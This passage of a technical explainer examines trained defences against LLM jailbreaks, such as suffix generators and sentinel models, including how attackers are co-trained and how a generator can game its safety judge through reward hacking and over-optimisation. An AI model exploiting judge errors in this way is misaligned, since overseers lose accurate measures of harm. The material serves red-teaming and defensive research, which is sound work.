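Liu and colleagues set both weights to 0.001. Ignoring the novelty bonus, a score gap of 0.01 between two suffixes then multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by 148, compared with 22,000 without the entropy bonus. If GPT-2 preferred one of two equally good suffixes by 10 to 1, the entropy bonus would reduce that to about 3 to 1. The entropy bonus therefore helps, but small differences in toxicity still have a large effect on which suffix the generator chooses.

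The novelty bonus might not measure how varied the sentinel's suffixes are. In the paper's notation, x* usually means the whole extended prompt, including the attacker's words. If the bonus is computed on all of that text, a new attack can raise it even when the suffix is unchanged. The entropy bonus avoids this problem because it depends only on what the sentinel adds.

Liu and colleagues compared plain reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with a diversity term from earlier red-teaming work, and a "curiosity" version with the novelty and entropy bonuses. They ran each method with five random seeds on two tasks, continuing film reviews and following instructions, using small GPT-2 models as the targets.

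The curiosity version of the attacker drew the most toxic replies from the unprotected target on both tasks. The choice of version made little visible difference to the defender, because the toxicity of replies to the extended prompts fell close to zero in all three.

The sentinel therefore did not need a variety bonus to do well on the toxicity score. However, the curiosity version gave bonuses to both the attacker and the sentinel, so its sentinel faced stronger attacks than the plain version's did. Isolating the effect of the bonuses on a defender would require giving them to the sentinel alone and keeping the attacks the same. Liu and colleagues also did not measure how varied the suffixes were, so it is unclear whether the plain sentinel came to repeat one suffix or whether the bonuses prevented this.

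### Whether collapse matters to a defender

The generator can repeat one suffix if that suffix makes the target refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one, because users would gain nothing from a second. Repetition is a failure in a red-team model because its purpose is to find many different faults.

If the generator gives every prompt the same suffix, the deployer has no reason to keep it, because a fixed string gives the same protection without running another model. The simplest check is to attach the generator's most common suffix to every test prompt, then compare the attack success rate and the answers to harmless prompts with those from the full generator. If they match, training produced nothing useful beyond that suffix.

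A fixed suffix is also easier to attack. Someone who learns or guesses it can append it to trial prompts and search for a prompt that works despite it, such as one that tells the target to disregard the reminder that follows. If the generator varies its suffixes, the attacker needs a prompt that works with many of them.

Variety can also help an attacker if some of the suffixes are weak. Suppose a generator's suffixes fail independently 5% of the time on a certain jailbreak. An attacker who sends that jailbreak 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If the generator always used one suffix that reliably stops the jailbreak, resending it would not help the attacker, except through randomness in the target's replies. The most useful variety for a defender is probably across prompts, with a consistently strong suffix for each.

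Collapse during training is more certain to do harm, because a generator that settles on one suffix early cannot discover better ones for the prompts where it fails. GX-Chen and colleagues also stress that variety helps a model explore and reach better solutions.

### Measuring collapse

The generator reports the probability of everything it writes, which makes entropy cheap to estimate. A program can sample suffixes for a prompt and average −log π(s | x). Dependence on the prompt takes one more step. The program averages each suffix's probability over all the test prompts to get π̄(s), and then estimates

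I(S; X) = E[ log π(s | x) − log π̄(s) ].

For 100 prompts with ten suffixes each, this means scoring 1,000 suffixes against each of the 100 prompts, which takes 100,000 passes through GPT-2 and no calls to the target or the judge.

Entropy can overstate variety because "please check whether this is harmful" and "please consider if this is harmful" count as different suffixes. The average distance between embeddings measures differences in meaning better. In the chat experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the variety of word sequences but reduced the variety of meaning, so either measure alone would have been misleading. A program can detect repeated words by calculating the share of distinct words in each suffix.

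None of these measures tests whether the variety is useful. Untrained GPT-2 would score well on dependence because its continuations follow the prompt's topic, yet it gave almost no protection as a sentinel. A more direct test is to swap suffixes between prompts. If a suffix written for a question about fraud protects just as well when attached to one about weapons, tailoring suffixes to prompts has no defensive value.

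Neither suffix paper reports any of these measurements. Liu and colleagues print four suffixes from their GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment, all different. Zhao and colleagues say their suffixes are highly diverse and support this with printed examples, including a set covering three jailbreaks and three harmless prompts. Their mutual information figures concern the target's output and don't measure how much the suffix depends on the prompt.

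Examples like these can rule out a generator that always writes the same suffix, but not much else. If a generator used one stock suffix for 30% of prompts, six randomly chosen examples would include it no more than once about 42% of the time. Because the examples show only one suffix per prompt, they also don't show how much the generator's output varies when it is given the same prompt again.

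## How the judge can be gamed

A generator can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes without intending to. Training reinforces a suffix that improves the judge's verdict, even if the reply is just as harmful. GPT-2 never receives the judge's instructions or the target's replies.

Gaming the judge is a form of reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines as optimisation that drives a model towards responses with high predicted reward but without correspondingly high true utility. Here, the predicted reward is the judge's verdict.

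In the BlueSuffix algorithm, the judge scores only the target's reply, so a suffix can affect the score only by changing that reply. This makes the judge harder to game than if it also read the suffix, but a suffix can still change the reply's tone, format or length.

The most dangerous result is a harmful reply that the judge passes. The measured ASR then falls while attackers still get what they asked for. A suffix can also earn full reward by making the target's replies harmless but useless, as when the target refuses benign requests. If the judge passes certain content in one style and fails it in another, the generator can learn to change the style without changing the content.

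### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels. The study ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful, and people then rated the flagged replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a sample of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

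The selection of replies partly explains this poor result. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the sample, so a judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would score exactly 50%. The sample also leaves out the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, and a suffix generator would exploit misses of that kind.

The study is better evidence of false alarms. People rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so they disagreed with StrongREJECT on about 78% of them. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) False alarms matter in suffix training because they give good suffixes a score of 0.

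*Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows one source of false alarms. The researchers train models to give useless answers, called honeypots, if a jailbreak succeeds. In one example, the model cheerfully agrees to a harmful request and then lists absurd steps that would achieve nothing. Four judges marked this reply harmful, while a human marked it not harmful. The researchers have released 5,000 honeypots that most current judges wrongly flag. Training with such a judge would discourage suffixes that turn harmful answers into nonsense, even though the nonsense wouldn't help an attacker.

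Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model was willing to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. By that standard, the four judges may have been right about the honeypot. A developer has to decide which standard to use before measuring a judge's errors.

Style can change a verdict even when people agree about the content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in three styles. Fresh human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The judges were less consistent, and one of the styles had a large effect on some of them:

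| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original style | Harmful replies missed, new style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

With only 50 harmful replies, each one accounts for two percentage points. Another style slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. Eiras and colleagues did not design these styles to deceive, so a generator could plausibly produce a similar effect by chance, and training would then reinforce it.

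Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges in *Style Over Substance* and found that style barely affected most of them, but a few had specific weaknesses. Telling one judge to grade only content cut its worst error about tenfold.

The judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that language models recognise overt harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This may partly explain why GPT-4o found so little harm in undefended LLaVA's replies to the financial-advice attacks.

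None of these studies tested GPT-4o with the BlueSuffix grading instructions. Pandey and colleagues describe large judges as accurate but too slow, so GPT-4o may well make fewer mistakes than the smaller judges.

### How training enlarges a small error

Suppose 19% of the suffixes GPT-2 writes for a prompt lead to safe replies, 1% lead to harmful replies that the judge passes, and 80% lead to harmful replies that it catches. This judge misses only one harmful reply in 81. Now suppose training raises the share of passing replies to 95% without changing the mix of safe and harmful replies among them. One in 20 passing replies is still harmful, so harmful replies that pass make up 4.75% of all replies. The measured ASR is 5%, but the true rate is 9.75%.

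The judge has not changed, but it now misses nearly half of the harmful replies that remain, because training has removed most of the harm that it can detect.

The gap widens if the false passes score higher than the safe replies. Suppose, as in the earlier example about choosing β, that safe suffixes average 0.9 because the judge wrongly fails a tenth of their replies, while the suffixes behind the false passes always score 1. At β = 0.05, this 0.1 advantage multiplies the odds of those suffixes relative to the safe ones by e², or about 7.4, which raises their share of the two groups' combined probability from 5% to 28%.

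The table gives the results at the optimum for several values of β.

| β | Divergence from GPT-2 | Measured ASR | True ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 nats | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 nats | 45.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.39 nats | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 nats | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.89 nats | 7.2% | 28.0% |
| 0.02 | 3.92 nats | 1.1% | 88.7% |

The measured ASR keeps falling as the penalty weakens, but the true ASR reaches its minimum of about 10% near β = 0.15 and then rises. At β = 0.02, replies are harmful more often than with the untrained GPT-2, yet the judge flags only 1.1% of them as harmful. A developer who chose β by measured ASR alone would pick the worst setting in the table.

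### Reward over-optimisation

Researchers had seen this pattern before anyone trained a defensive suffix. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023, first released in 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels and then optimised a policy against the proxy. The gold score rose at first, then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

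With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and the amount of its training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. It returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If the best policy were 5 nats from the reference policy, a policy 37 nats away would be no better than the untrained model, provided the formula still held at that distance.

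Lambert describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. In that study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A generator as small as GPT-2 might do the same, for example by finding suffixes that make replies shorter.

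*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the safe distance depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. Both the gold reward and the divergence at which it peaks vary with that number. A developer who uses an existing model such as GPT-4o as the judge has no equivalent figure for setting a limit.

The closest test with safety judges gave a less clear result. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* searches for an offensive suffix with the judge's verdict as its reward, which is the reverse of training a defensive suffix. As the attacks that the researchers tracked progressed, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. The researchers suggest that such attacks may be optimizing for noise in the judge.

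### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

A KL penalty limits gaming by penalizing suffixes that the reference policy rarely writes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. The probability of very large errors then falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are not especially rare.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying extremely close to the reference policy and being no more useful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure loses its value when people aim for it.

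A made-up case shows why the penalty has so little effect. Suppose a judge with no upper limit on its scores gives 1,000 to a useless output that the reference policy writes once in ten million attempts. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts gains about 1 in average reward, but its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.008 nats. If the distribution of scores has a heavy tail, there are always more extreme outputs that would earn more reward for the same divergence.

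Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure, so it can't occur with the scores in either suffix paper, which are bounded. But a bounded reward can still be gamed in the ordinary way, as in the worked example, where every score was between 0 and 1.

Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, and both looked light-tailed on the whole. They also searched for strings of tokens that earn unusually high scores. Using the best string in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.03. They show that a KL penalty allows good outcomes when errors are light-tailed, but only if the errors are also independent of true utility, which they doubt is true in practice.

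Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made the tails heavy by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of the outputs but exaggerates the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored it with a stronger reward model not used in training. With an ordinary KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed.

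Replacing KL with Rényi divergence gave steadier results, and the second model's score usually rose and then levelled off. Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_s π(s | x)^α · π_ref(s | x)^(1−α).

For α above 1, Rényi divergence penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output much more than KL does. In the made-up case, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 2.4 nats, compared with 0.008 for KL. The experiment has little bearing on a yes-or-no reward, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

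### GPT-4o as both trainer and examiner in BlueSuffix

BlueSuffix uses GPT-4o both to provide the reward during training and to decide which replies count as harmful in the reported ASRs. Zhao and colleagues print only one judge prompt, so the grading instructions were probably the same in training and evaluation. If the generator learned to exploit an error in GPT-4o's judgement, the same error would lower the reported ASR.

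GPT-4o also acted as the text purifier by rewriting the prompts, assessed whether the target answered harmless prompts accurately, and rated how well the processed prompts kept their original meaning. A blind spot in GPT-4o could therefore affect both the defence and several of its tests.

Zhao and colleagues tested the generator on attacks, question sets and target models that were not part of its training, which helps to show that it did not merely learn the quirks of LLaVA or of one attack. But GPT-4o judged every test, so a style that sways GPT-4o could have improved every result. Using the same judge for training and testing may also favour BlueSuffix over the rival defences, since, as far as the paper describes them, none of those was trained using GPT-4o's verdicts.

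Gaming may have been limited. In the printed examples, LLaVA recognises the harmful request and explains why it won't help. If suffixes that produce such refusals are easy to find, and GPT-4o rarely misjudges a refusal, a misleading suffix would score little or no higher than one that produces a refusal. The examples are too few to show that such refusals were typical.

The only separate check in the paper uses the Perspective API, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely people are to consider a comment toxic. LLaVA's replies to the BAP attack averaged 0.2014 without a defence and 0.0271 with BlueSuffix. For comparison, replies to the original questions, before BAP strengthened them, averaged 0.0746, and Google's sample of a friendly greeting scored 0.0260.

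Training did not use Perspective, so the generator could not learn its weaknesses. The fall in its scores is therefore independent evidence that the defended replies use less toxic language. However, Zhao and colleagues call Perspective relatively lenient and say it may not be suitable for detecting jailbreaks.

Zhao and colleagues' own figures support this caution. GPT-4o judged 61% of the undefended replies harmful. Even if all the other replies had scored 0 on Perspective, the harmful ones would have averaged only 0.33, so many of them must have received fairly low toxicity scores. A suffix that merely made harmful replies more polite would also lower the toxicity score. Zhao and colleagues did not report Perspective scores for the rival defences, so the check can't show whether BlueSuffix would keep its lead under another judge.

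### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to test with a judge that had no role in training, as Huang and colleagues did for their rewriting method. A large difference between the two judges' results would be a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence because judges often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured judges' accuracy on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right on only 17% to 30% of these replies.

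Shared mistakes also limit ensembles, which combine several judges. In the human-labelled data, almost all the judges sometimes gave the same wrong verdict, and averaging their scores did not produce a clear match with human ratings. If their errors were independent, four judges that each missed 5% of harmful replies would all miss the same reply only about six times in a million. Requiring every judge to pass a reply also adds false alarms. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies independently, four judges together would reject about 19% of them.

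Another option is to test only on requests that judges handle well. The same researchers found that keeping the 41 requests with the most reliable verdicts raised average accuracy to 70%. Judges still make many errors on those requests, and the smaller test leaves out the difficult cases where a defence might be failing unnoticed.

Human labels are the most direct check. People can't provide the hundreds of thousands of verdicts that training may need, but they can label a sample of the final replies. The true ASR is then

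true ASR = ASR · p + (1 − ASR) · m,

where p is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful and m is the share of passed replies that are really harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects ASRs by multiplying them by p alone. This made a large difference for an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. On one small model, the correction moved that attack from the highest ASR to the lowest.

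A defender also needs to know m, the share of passing replies that are harmful, because a generator that games the judge produces harmful replies that pass. In the worked example at β = 0.05, almost none of the flagged replies are harmful, but about 30% of the passing replies are. Multiplying by p alone would give an ASR of almost zero, while the full formula gives 28%. To be 95% confident that m is below 1%, people would have to read about 300 randomly chosen passing replies and find none harmful.

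Developers can also retrain the judge on its mistakes. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, describes a system that looks for cases where a language model gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly. They repair the reward model first, then use it to train the language model. They argue that training the language model alone would keep reinforcing the unsafe behaviour, because the faulty reward model would still favour it. But ARES relies on another language model to decide which answers are unsafe, so harm that this model also misses would remain. A generator trained against the repaired judge might also find new errors, and the developer would then have to repeat the process.

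Changing the training algorithm may also help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the objective, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. In its experiments, this method worked better than a KL penalty and prevented models from gaming a judge on mathematics tasks. Nobody appears to have tried it with a safety judge and a suffix generator.

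Early stopping ends training before gaming outweighs any real reduction in harm. The BlueSuffix stopping rule gives little protection because it relies on the training judge's score, which gaming raises. A limit on the divergence would be safer. In the worked example, the true ASR is lowest at a divergence of about 1.6 nats, but a developer would need a reliable measure of harm to find that point.

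Stopping early may do as much as a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the penalty's effect on the gold score as equivalent to early stopping, but a reader in an online discussion of the paper found this hard to check from the graphs and asked whether the comparison had been quantified.

A developer could instead save copies of the generator during training and keep the one that scores best with a held-out judge. Choosing among many copies favours those that happen to benefit from that judge's errors, so the final ASR should come from a third judge or from human labels.

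## Training against an attacker that changes

Even with a perfect judge, training optimises a suffix generator's average performance on its training prompts and does not penalise it for failing against other kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues trained the BlueSuffix generator on a fixed set of BAP attacks, though they also tested the finished defence against an adaptive attack. Real attackers choose their methods after the defence is in place and can avoid the ones it stops.

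As the generator improves, it also has fewer failures to learn from in a fixed set of prompts. An attacker trained at the same time can keep supplying prompts on which the generator still fails.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which researchers find faults in a finished model and developers then retrain it. The defence is always behind, while the attacker specialises in faults that the developers have since repaired. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model, its attacks became more alike and came to rely on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from 1,000 different requests. An attacker trained alongside a changing defender wrote attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning.

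### The sentinel and its attacker

The sentinel model of Liu and colleagues (a different team) trains alongside an attacking model. In the main experiments, both start as copies of GPT-2. The attacker π_A reads a starting text z and writes an attack x, and the sentinel π adds a suffix s. The target F then replies to the attack twice, without the suffix and with it:

x ~ π_A(· | z), s ~ π(· | x), y ~ F(x), y* ~ F(x ‖ s).

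With R for the toxicity of a reply, from 0 to 1, the two objectives are

attacker: maximise E[ R(y) − β₁ · KL(π_A ‖ π_A,ref) + β₂ · B_A ],

sentinel: minimise E[ R(y*) + β₁ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β₂ · B ].

B_A and B are the novelty and entropy bonuses, and each KL penalty compares a model with its own frozen copy.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The leader normally plans for the follower's best response. Here the attacker is the leader, but its reward depends only on y, the reply to the attack without the sentinel's suffix. The attacks change during training, but the attacker never learns to beat the sentinel because the sentinel's response does not affect the attacker's reward.

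Suppose attack A elicits replies with a toxicity of 0.9 from the undefended target but 0 once the sentinel adds a suffix, while attack B scores 0.6 without the suffix and 0.5 with it. Training steers the attacker towards A, so the sentinel rarely trains against B and has little chance to improve against it. A real adversary attacking the defended target would use B. The novelty bonus helps somewhat because it rewards the attacker for trying unfamiliar prompts.

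### Rewarding the attacker for beating the defence

An obvious change is to reward the attacker for the toxicity of the defended reply. Liu, Jiang and colleagues do the equivalent in Self-RedTeam, but they train the answering model itself instead of a suffix generator. One model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless request to make it look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. The attacker gains when the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses by the same amount. Including harmless requests stops the defender from winning by refusing everything.

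They prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of game is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, and the proof assumes that a refusal scores 0, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt gave the defender less than this average, the attacker would switch to it. Every prompt therefore gets a reply that scores at least 0, which the reward model counts as safe.

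The proof does not apply to a suffix generator, because a generator can only add text to the prompt and cannot itself refuse. For some jailbreaks, there may be no suffix that makes the target refuse. Even for a model that answers prompts itself, "safe" here means only that the reward model accepts the reply, and training may never reach an equilibrium.

In experiments on five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, training against a changing attacker protected models better than training on fixed attacks. It reduced attack success rates by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. These results support training against a changing attacker in general, but nobody appears to have tested a suffix generator against an attacker whose reward comes from defended replies.

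### One round of sentinel training

In the instruction-following task, the program draws three instructions from a public set called Alpaca and puts them in a numbered list. The attacker writes a 20-token fourth item. The target answers that item alone in at most 30 tokens, and a hate-speech classifier scores the reply. The sentinel then reads the whole list and continues it with a 20-token suffix. The target answers the fourth item and the suffix together, without seeing the first three items, and the classifier scores this second reply.

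After collecting 128 attacks, the program uses PPO to update the attacker and the sentinel in turn, each using its own reward. It trains on the stored results four times before collecting new ones. No gradient passes between the two models, so training the sentinel does not weaken the attacker.

The list helps explain why some of the sentinel's suffixes look odd. One ends with "6. Explain", the start of a new list item, and the target's reply begins partway through a list about communities. A real user's prompt has no such list around it, so a deployer would have to either add one to the sentinel's input or retrain the sentinel on ordinary prompts.

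### Three ways to share value estimates

Liu and colleagues thought training might be unstable because the attacker has no information about the sentinel, so they tried sharing information between the two models' PPO value functions. Each value function has an encoder g, which turns text into numbers, and a decoder f, which turns those numbers into a predicted reward.

The attacker and the sentinel can have independent value functions, each with its own encoder and decoder, or share a centralised value function with one encoder and decoder. Sharing can cause instability because a single network has to predict very different rewards for two opponents.

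The partially shared version keeps the separate encoders and decoders, but gives each model an extra encoder whose weights come from its opponent's. For the sentinel, the prediction from a text u is

V(u) = f( g(u) ‖ sg(g′_A(u)) ),

where g′_A is the extra encoder and ‖ joins the two lists of numbers. The label sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that errors in this prediction do not change the extra encoder's weights.

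They ran each version with five random seeds. When the task was to continue film reviews, partial sharing gave more consistent results than independent value functions but otherwise performed about as well. In instruction following, it produced a clearly better sentinel against attacks of similar strength. The attacker's value function still predicts a reward that does not depend on the sentinel, so sharing does not make the attacker adaptive.

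### Results on small and large targets

In the film-review task, the starting text was the first four words of a review, and the attacker and the sentinel each added 10 tokens. In both tasks, when attacks on the GPT-2 targets suddenly improved, the toxicity of the defended replies fluctuated and then fell back close to zero. The sentinel therefore seems to have adapted to the new attacks.

Liu and colleagues summarise each run with a single number,

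½ · (1 − R(y)) + ½ · R(y*),

where lower is better. This number can improve even if the sentinel does not. If the defended toxicity is already 0, an attacker whose own score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the result from 0.3 to 0.05. The toxicity of the defended replies is therefore a better guide to the sentinel's performance.

The same method worked on two larger targets, GPT-3.5-Turbo and a compressed copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat. After about 1,000 to 1,500 epochs, the attacks drew more toxic replies from the undefended targets, while replies from the defended targets had become less toxic. In all four GPT-3.5-Turbo examples shown in the paper, the suffix reduced the probability of a toxic reply to 0.1%.

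The paper reports these results as curves recorded during training, so the attacks came from the same attacker that the sentinel was learning to stop. It acknowledges that this attacker may have missed whole categories of harmful prompts, and it leaves open whether a sentinel trained for one target model would protect another.

They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, using a version of GPT-2 specialised for image prompts in both roles. The sentinel added 10 tokens to each prompt, which greatly reduced the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work.

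### Comparison with retraining the target

Liu and colleagues compared using the sentinel with using PPO to make the target itself less toxic. This experiment had no attacker, and training used a fixed set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts. The sentinel had 125 million weights. The table gives average toxicity on 400 test examples.

| Target | Unchanged target | Target retrained with PPO | Unchanged target with sentinel |
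|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.069 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.124 |

The sentinel had the lowest toxicity at every size, and for GPT-J it required training about one-fiftieth as many weights. But toxicity varied widely between examples, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.34. If the samples are independent, the sentinel's lead over retraining is about 2.7 standard errors for the smallest target and about 1.3 for the other two, so the lead is clear only for the smallest.

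The scoring also favours the sentinel. A target alone wrote up to 30 tokens. With the sentinel, each model wrote up to 15, and the classifier scored the two parts together. The sentinel could therefore lower the score by writing harmless text itself, even if the target's part was as toxic as before.

### The usefulness test

Another experiment tested whether the sentinel makes answers worse. It used 500 questions from a set called HarmfulQA, a larger sentinel with 1.1 billion weights, and an automated evaluator. Here the sentinel wrote the first 15 tokens of the reply instead of a suffix to the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared a sentinel trained only on fixed prompts with one that then trained against the changing attacker:

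| Target | Measure | No sentinel | Sentinel, fixed prompts only | Sentinel, then changing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | Correctness | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | Toxicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Correctness | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Toxicity | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Correctness | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
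| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxicity | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The sentinel that was also trained against the changing attacker did better on both measures for all three targets. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a changing attacker helps. But that sentinel also had more training, which may explain some of the improvement.

Both sentinels made answers less correct on every target. Llama-2's overall score still rose slightly with the second sentinel, from 0.8425 to 0.8475, because half of that score measures bias and toxicity. The test questions came from a collection of harmful questions, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

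### Updating the defence during use

The sentinel stops learning once training ends, so an iterative attack can keep probing the same defence. Kaneko and colleagues address this with online learning, in which they continue to train their rewriting model while people use it. A suffix generator could be trained online in a similar way.

Before deployment, reinforcement learning compares the target's reply y with two reference texts, a good answer a and a refusal d. With S for a similarity score between 0 and 1, the reward for a harmless prompt is

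R(y) = S(y, a) − max( (S(y, d) − S(a, d)) / (1 − S(a, d) + ε), 0 ),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty applies only if the reply is more like a refusal than the good answer is.

Suppose the two reference texts have a similarity of 0.4. A reply identical to the good answer earns 1, while a refusal earns 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. A vague reply with a similarity of 0.6 to the answer and 0.7 to the refusal earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. For harmful prompts, a and d swap places in the formula, so the refusal earns 1 and the full answer earns −0.6.

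This reward doesn't need a judge, but it requires reference texts for every training prompt. It can also be inaccurate, since a safe reply worded differently from the reference refusal gets a lower reward.

### Replay and damping

Live prompts come without reference answers. Instead, the program searches the target's reply for any of 208 refusal phrases. If it finds one, it treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make the refusal firmer, using the reward

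R(y) = S(y, d) − α · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

θ is the rewriter's current weights, and θ₀ is its weights before deployment. The second term discourages large changes, much as a KL penalty does, but it measures changes in weights instead of output. It is the same for every rewrite sampled at a given moment, so including it in an ordinary reward would have no effect on average, and the program has to differentiate it directly.

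The program updates the rewriter after every five prompts. Each update also replays some harmful and harmless prompts from the original training data, with their original rewards, so that the rewriter doesn't forget how to handle other requests.

An iterative attack produces many similar prompts in a row, which could push the weights repeatedly in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore shrink the part of each gradient that repeats earlier ones, a method they call Past-Direction Gradient Damping. With g for the new gradient and v for a running average of past gradients, the steps are

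g∥ = (g · v / |v|²) v,  g⊥ = g − g∥,

g′ = 0.01 · g∥ + g⊥,  v_new = 0.8 · v + 0.2 · g.

The first line splits g into a part along the old direction, v, and a part perpendicular to it. The update uses g′, which keeps 1% of the first part and all of the second. For example, if v points along the first axis and g is (3, 1), then g′ is (0.03, 1).

The formula also damps gradients that point the opposite way to v. So if a run of bad updates pushes the rewriter too far towards refusal, the first updates in the other direction will be weak. The effect fades fairly quickly, because a gradient's weight in the average halves about every three updates.

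### Results with and without online updates

Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on about 2,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless tasks in random order, updating the rewriter throughout. They tested each attack method on a rewriter that had previously trained only on the other methods, and ran the attacks directly against the defended target. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier Llama Guard flagged as harmful, averaged over the attack methods. Among the other rewriting defences they tested, Prompt Restoration, which guesses the original request from the target's reply, had the lowest average.

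| Target | No defence | Prompt Restoration | Trained rewriter, no online updates | Trained rewriter, online updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8% | 52.8% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion weights | 84.4% | 61.4% | 53.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 94.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 32.4% |

Online updates reduced the attack success rate by a further 35% to 41% in relative terms. LLMStinger, an attack that itself uses reinforcement learning, succeeded against Llama 3 99% of the time with no defence and 62% with the fixed rewriter, and it still succeeded 36% of the time with online updates. Online updates also helped against two attacks that don't depend on repeated attempts.

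Damping was the most important safeguard. Removing it raised the Llama Guard rate on Llama 3 by 10.9 points, while removing the limit on weight changes raised it by 1.9 points and removing replay raised it by 1.1. Tests in four other languages mostly gave similar results, but in German, for example, online updates raised the rate for one attack on OLMo 2 from 45% to 50%.

The rewriter's advantage over three defences that inspect the target's gradients or internal states was much smaller. It was at most 5.3 points on any measure, and in two comparisons the other defence did slightly better. Those three defences need access to the target's weights, while the rewriter also works when the target is available only through an API.

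For harmless tasks, the measure was perplexity, which is lower when the target's output fits the reference answer better. On GPT-4o mini it was 6.8 with no defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with online updates. The other two targets showed the same pattern, so online updates lost only a little of the fixed rewriter's benefit. However, perplexity doesn't measure how often the target refuses harmless requests, the error that online updates seem most likely to cause.

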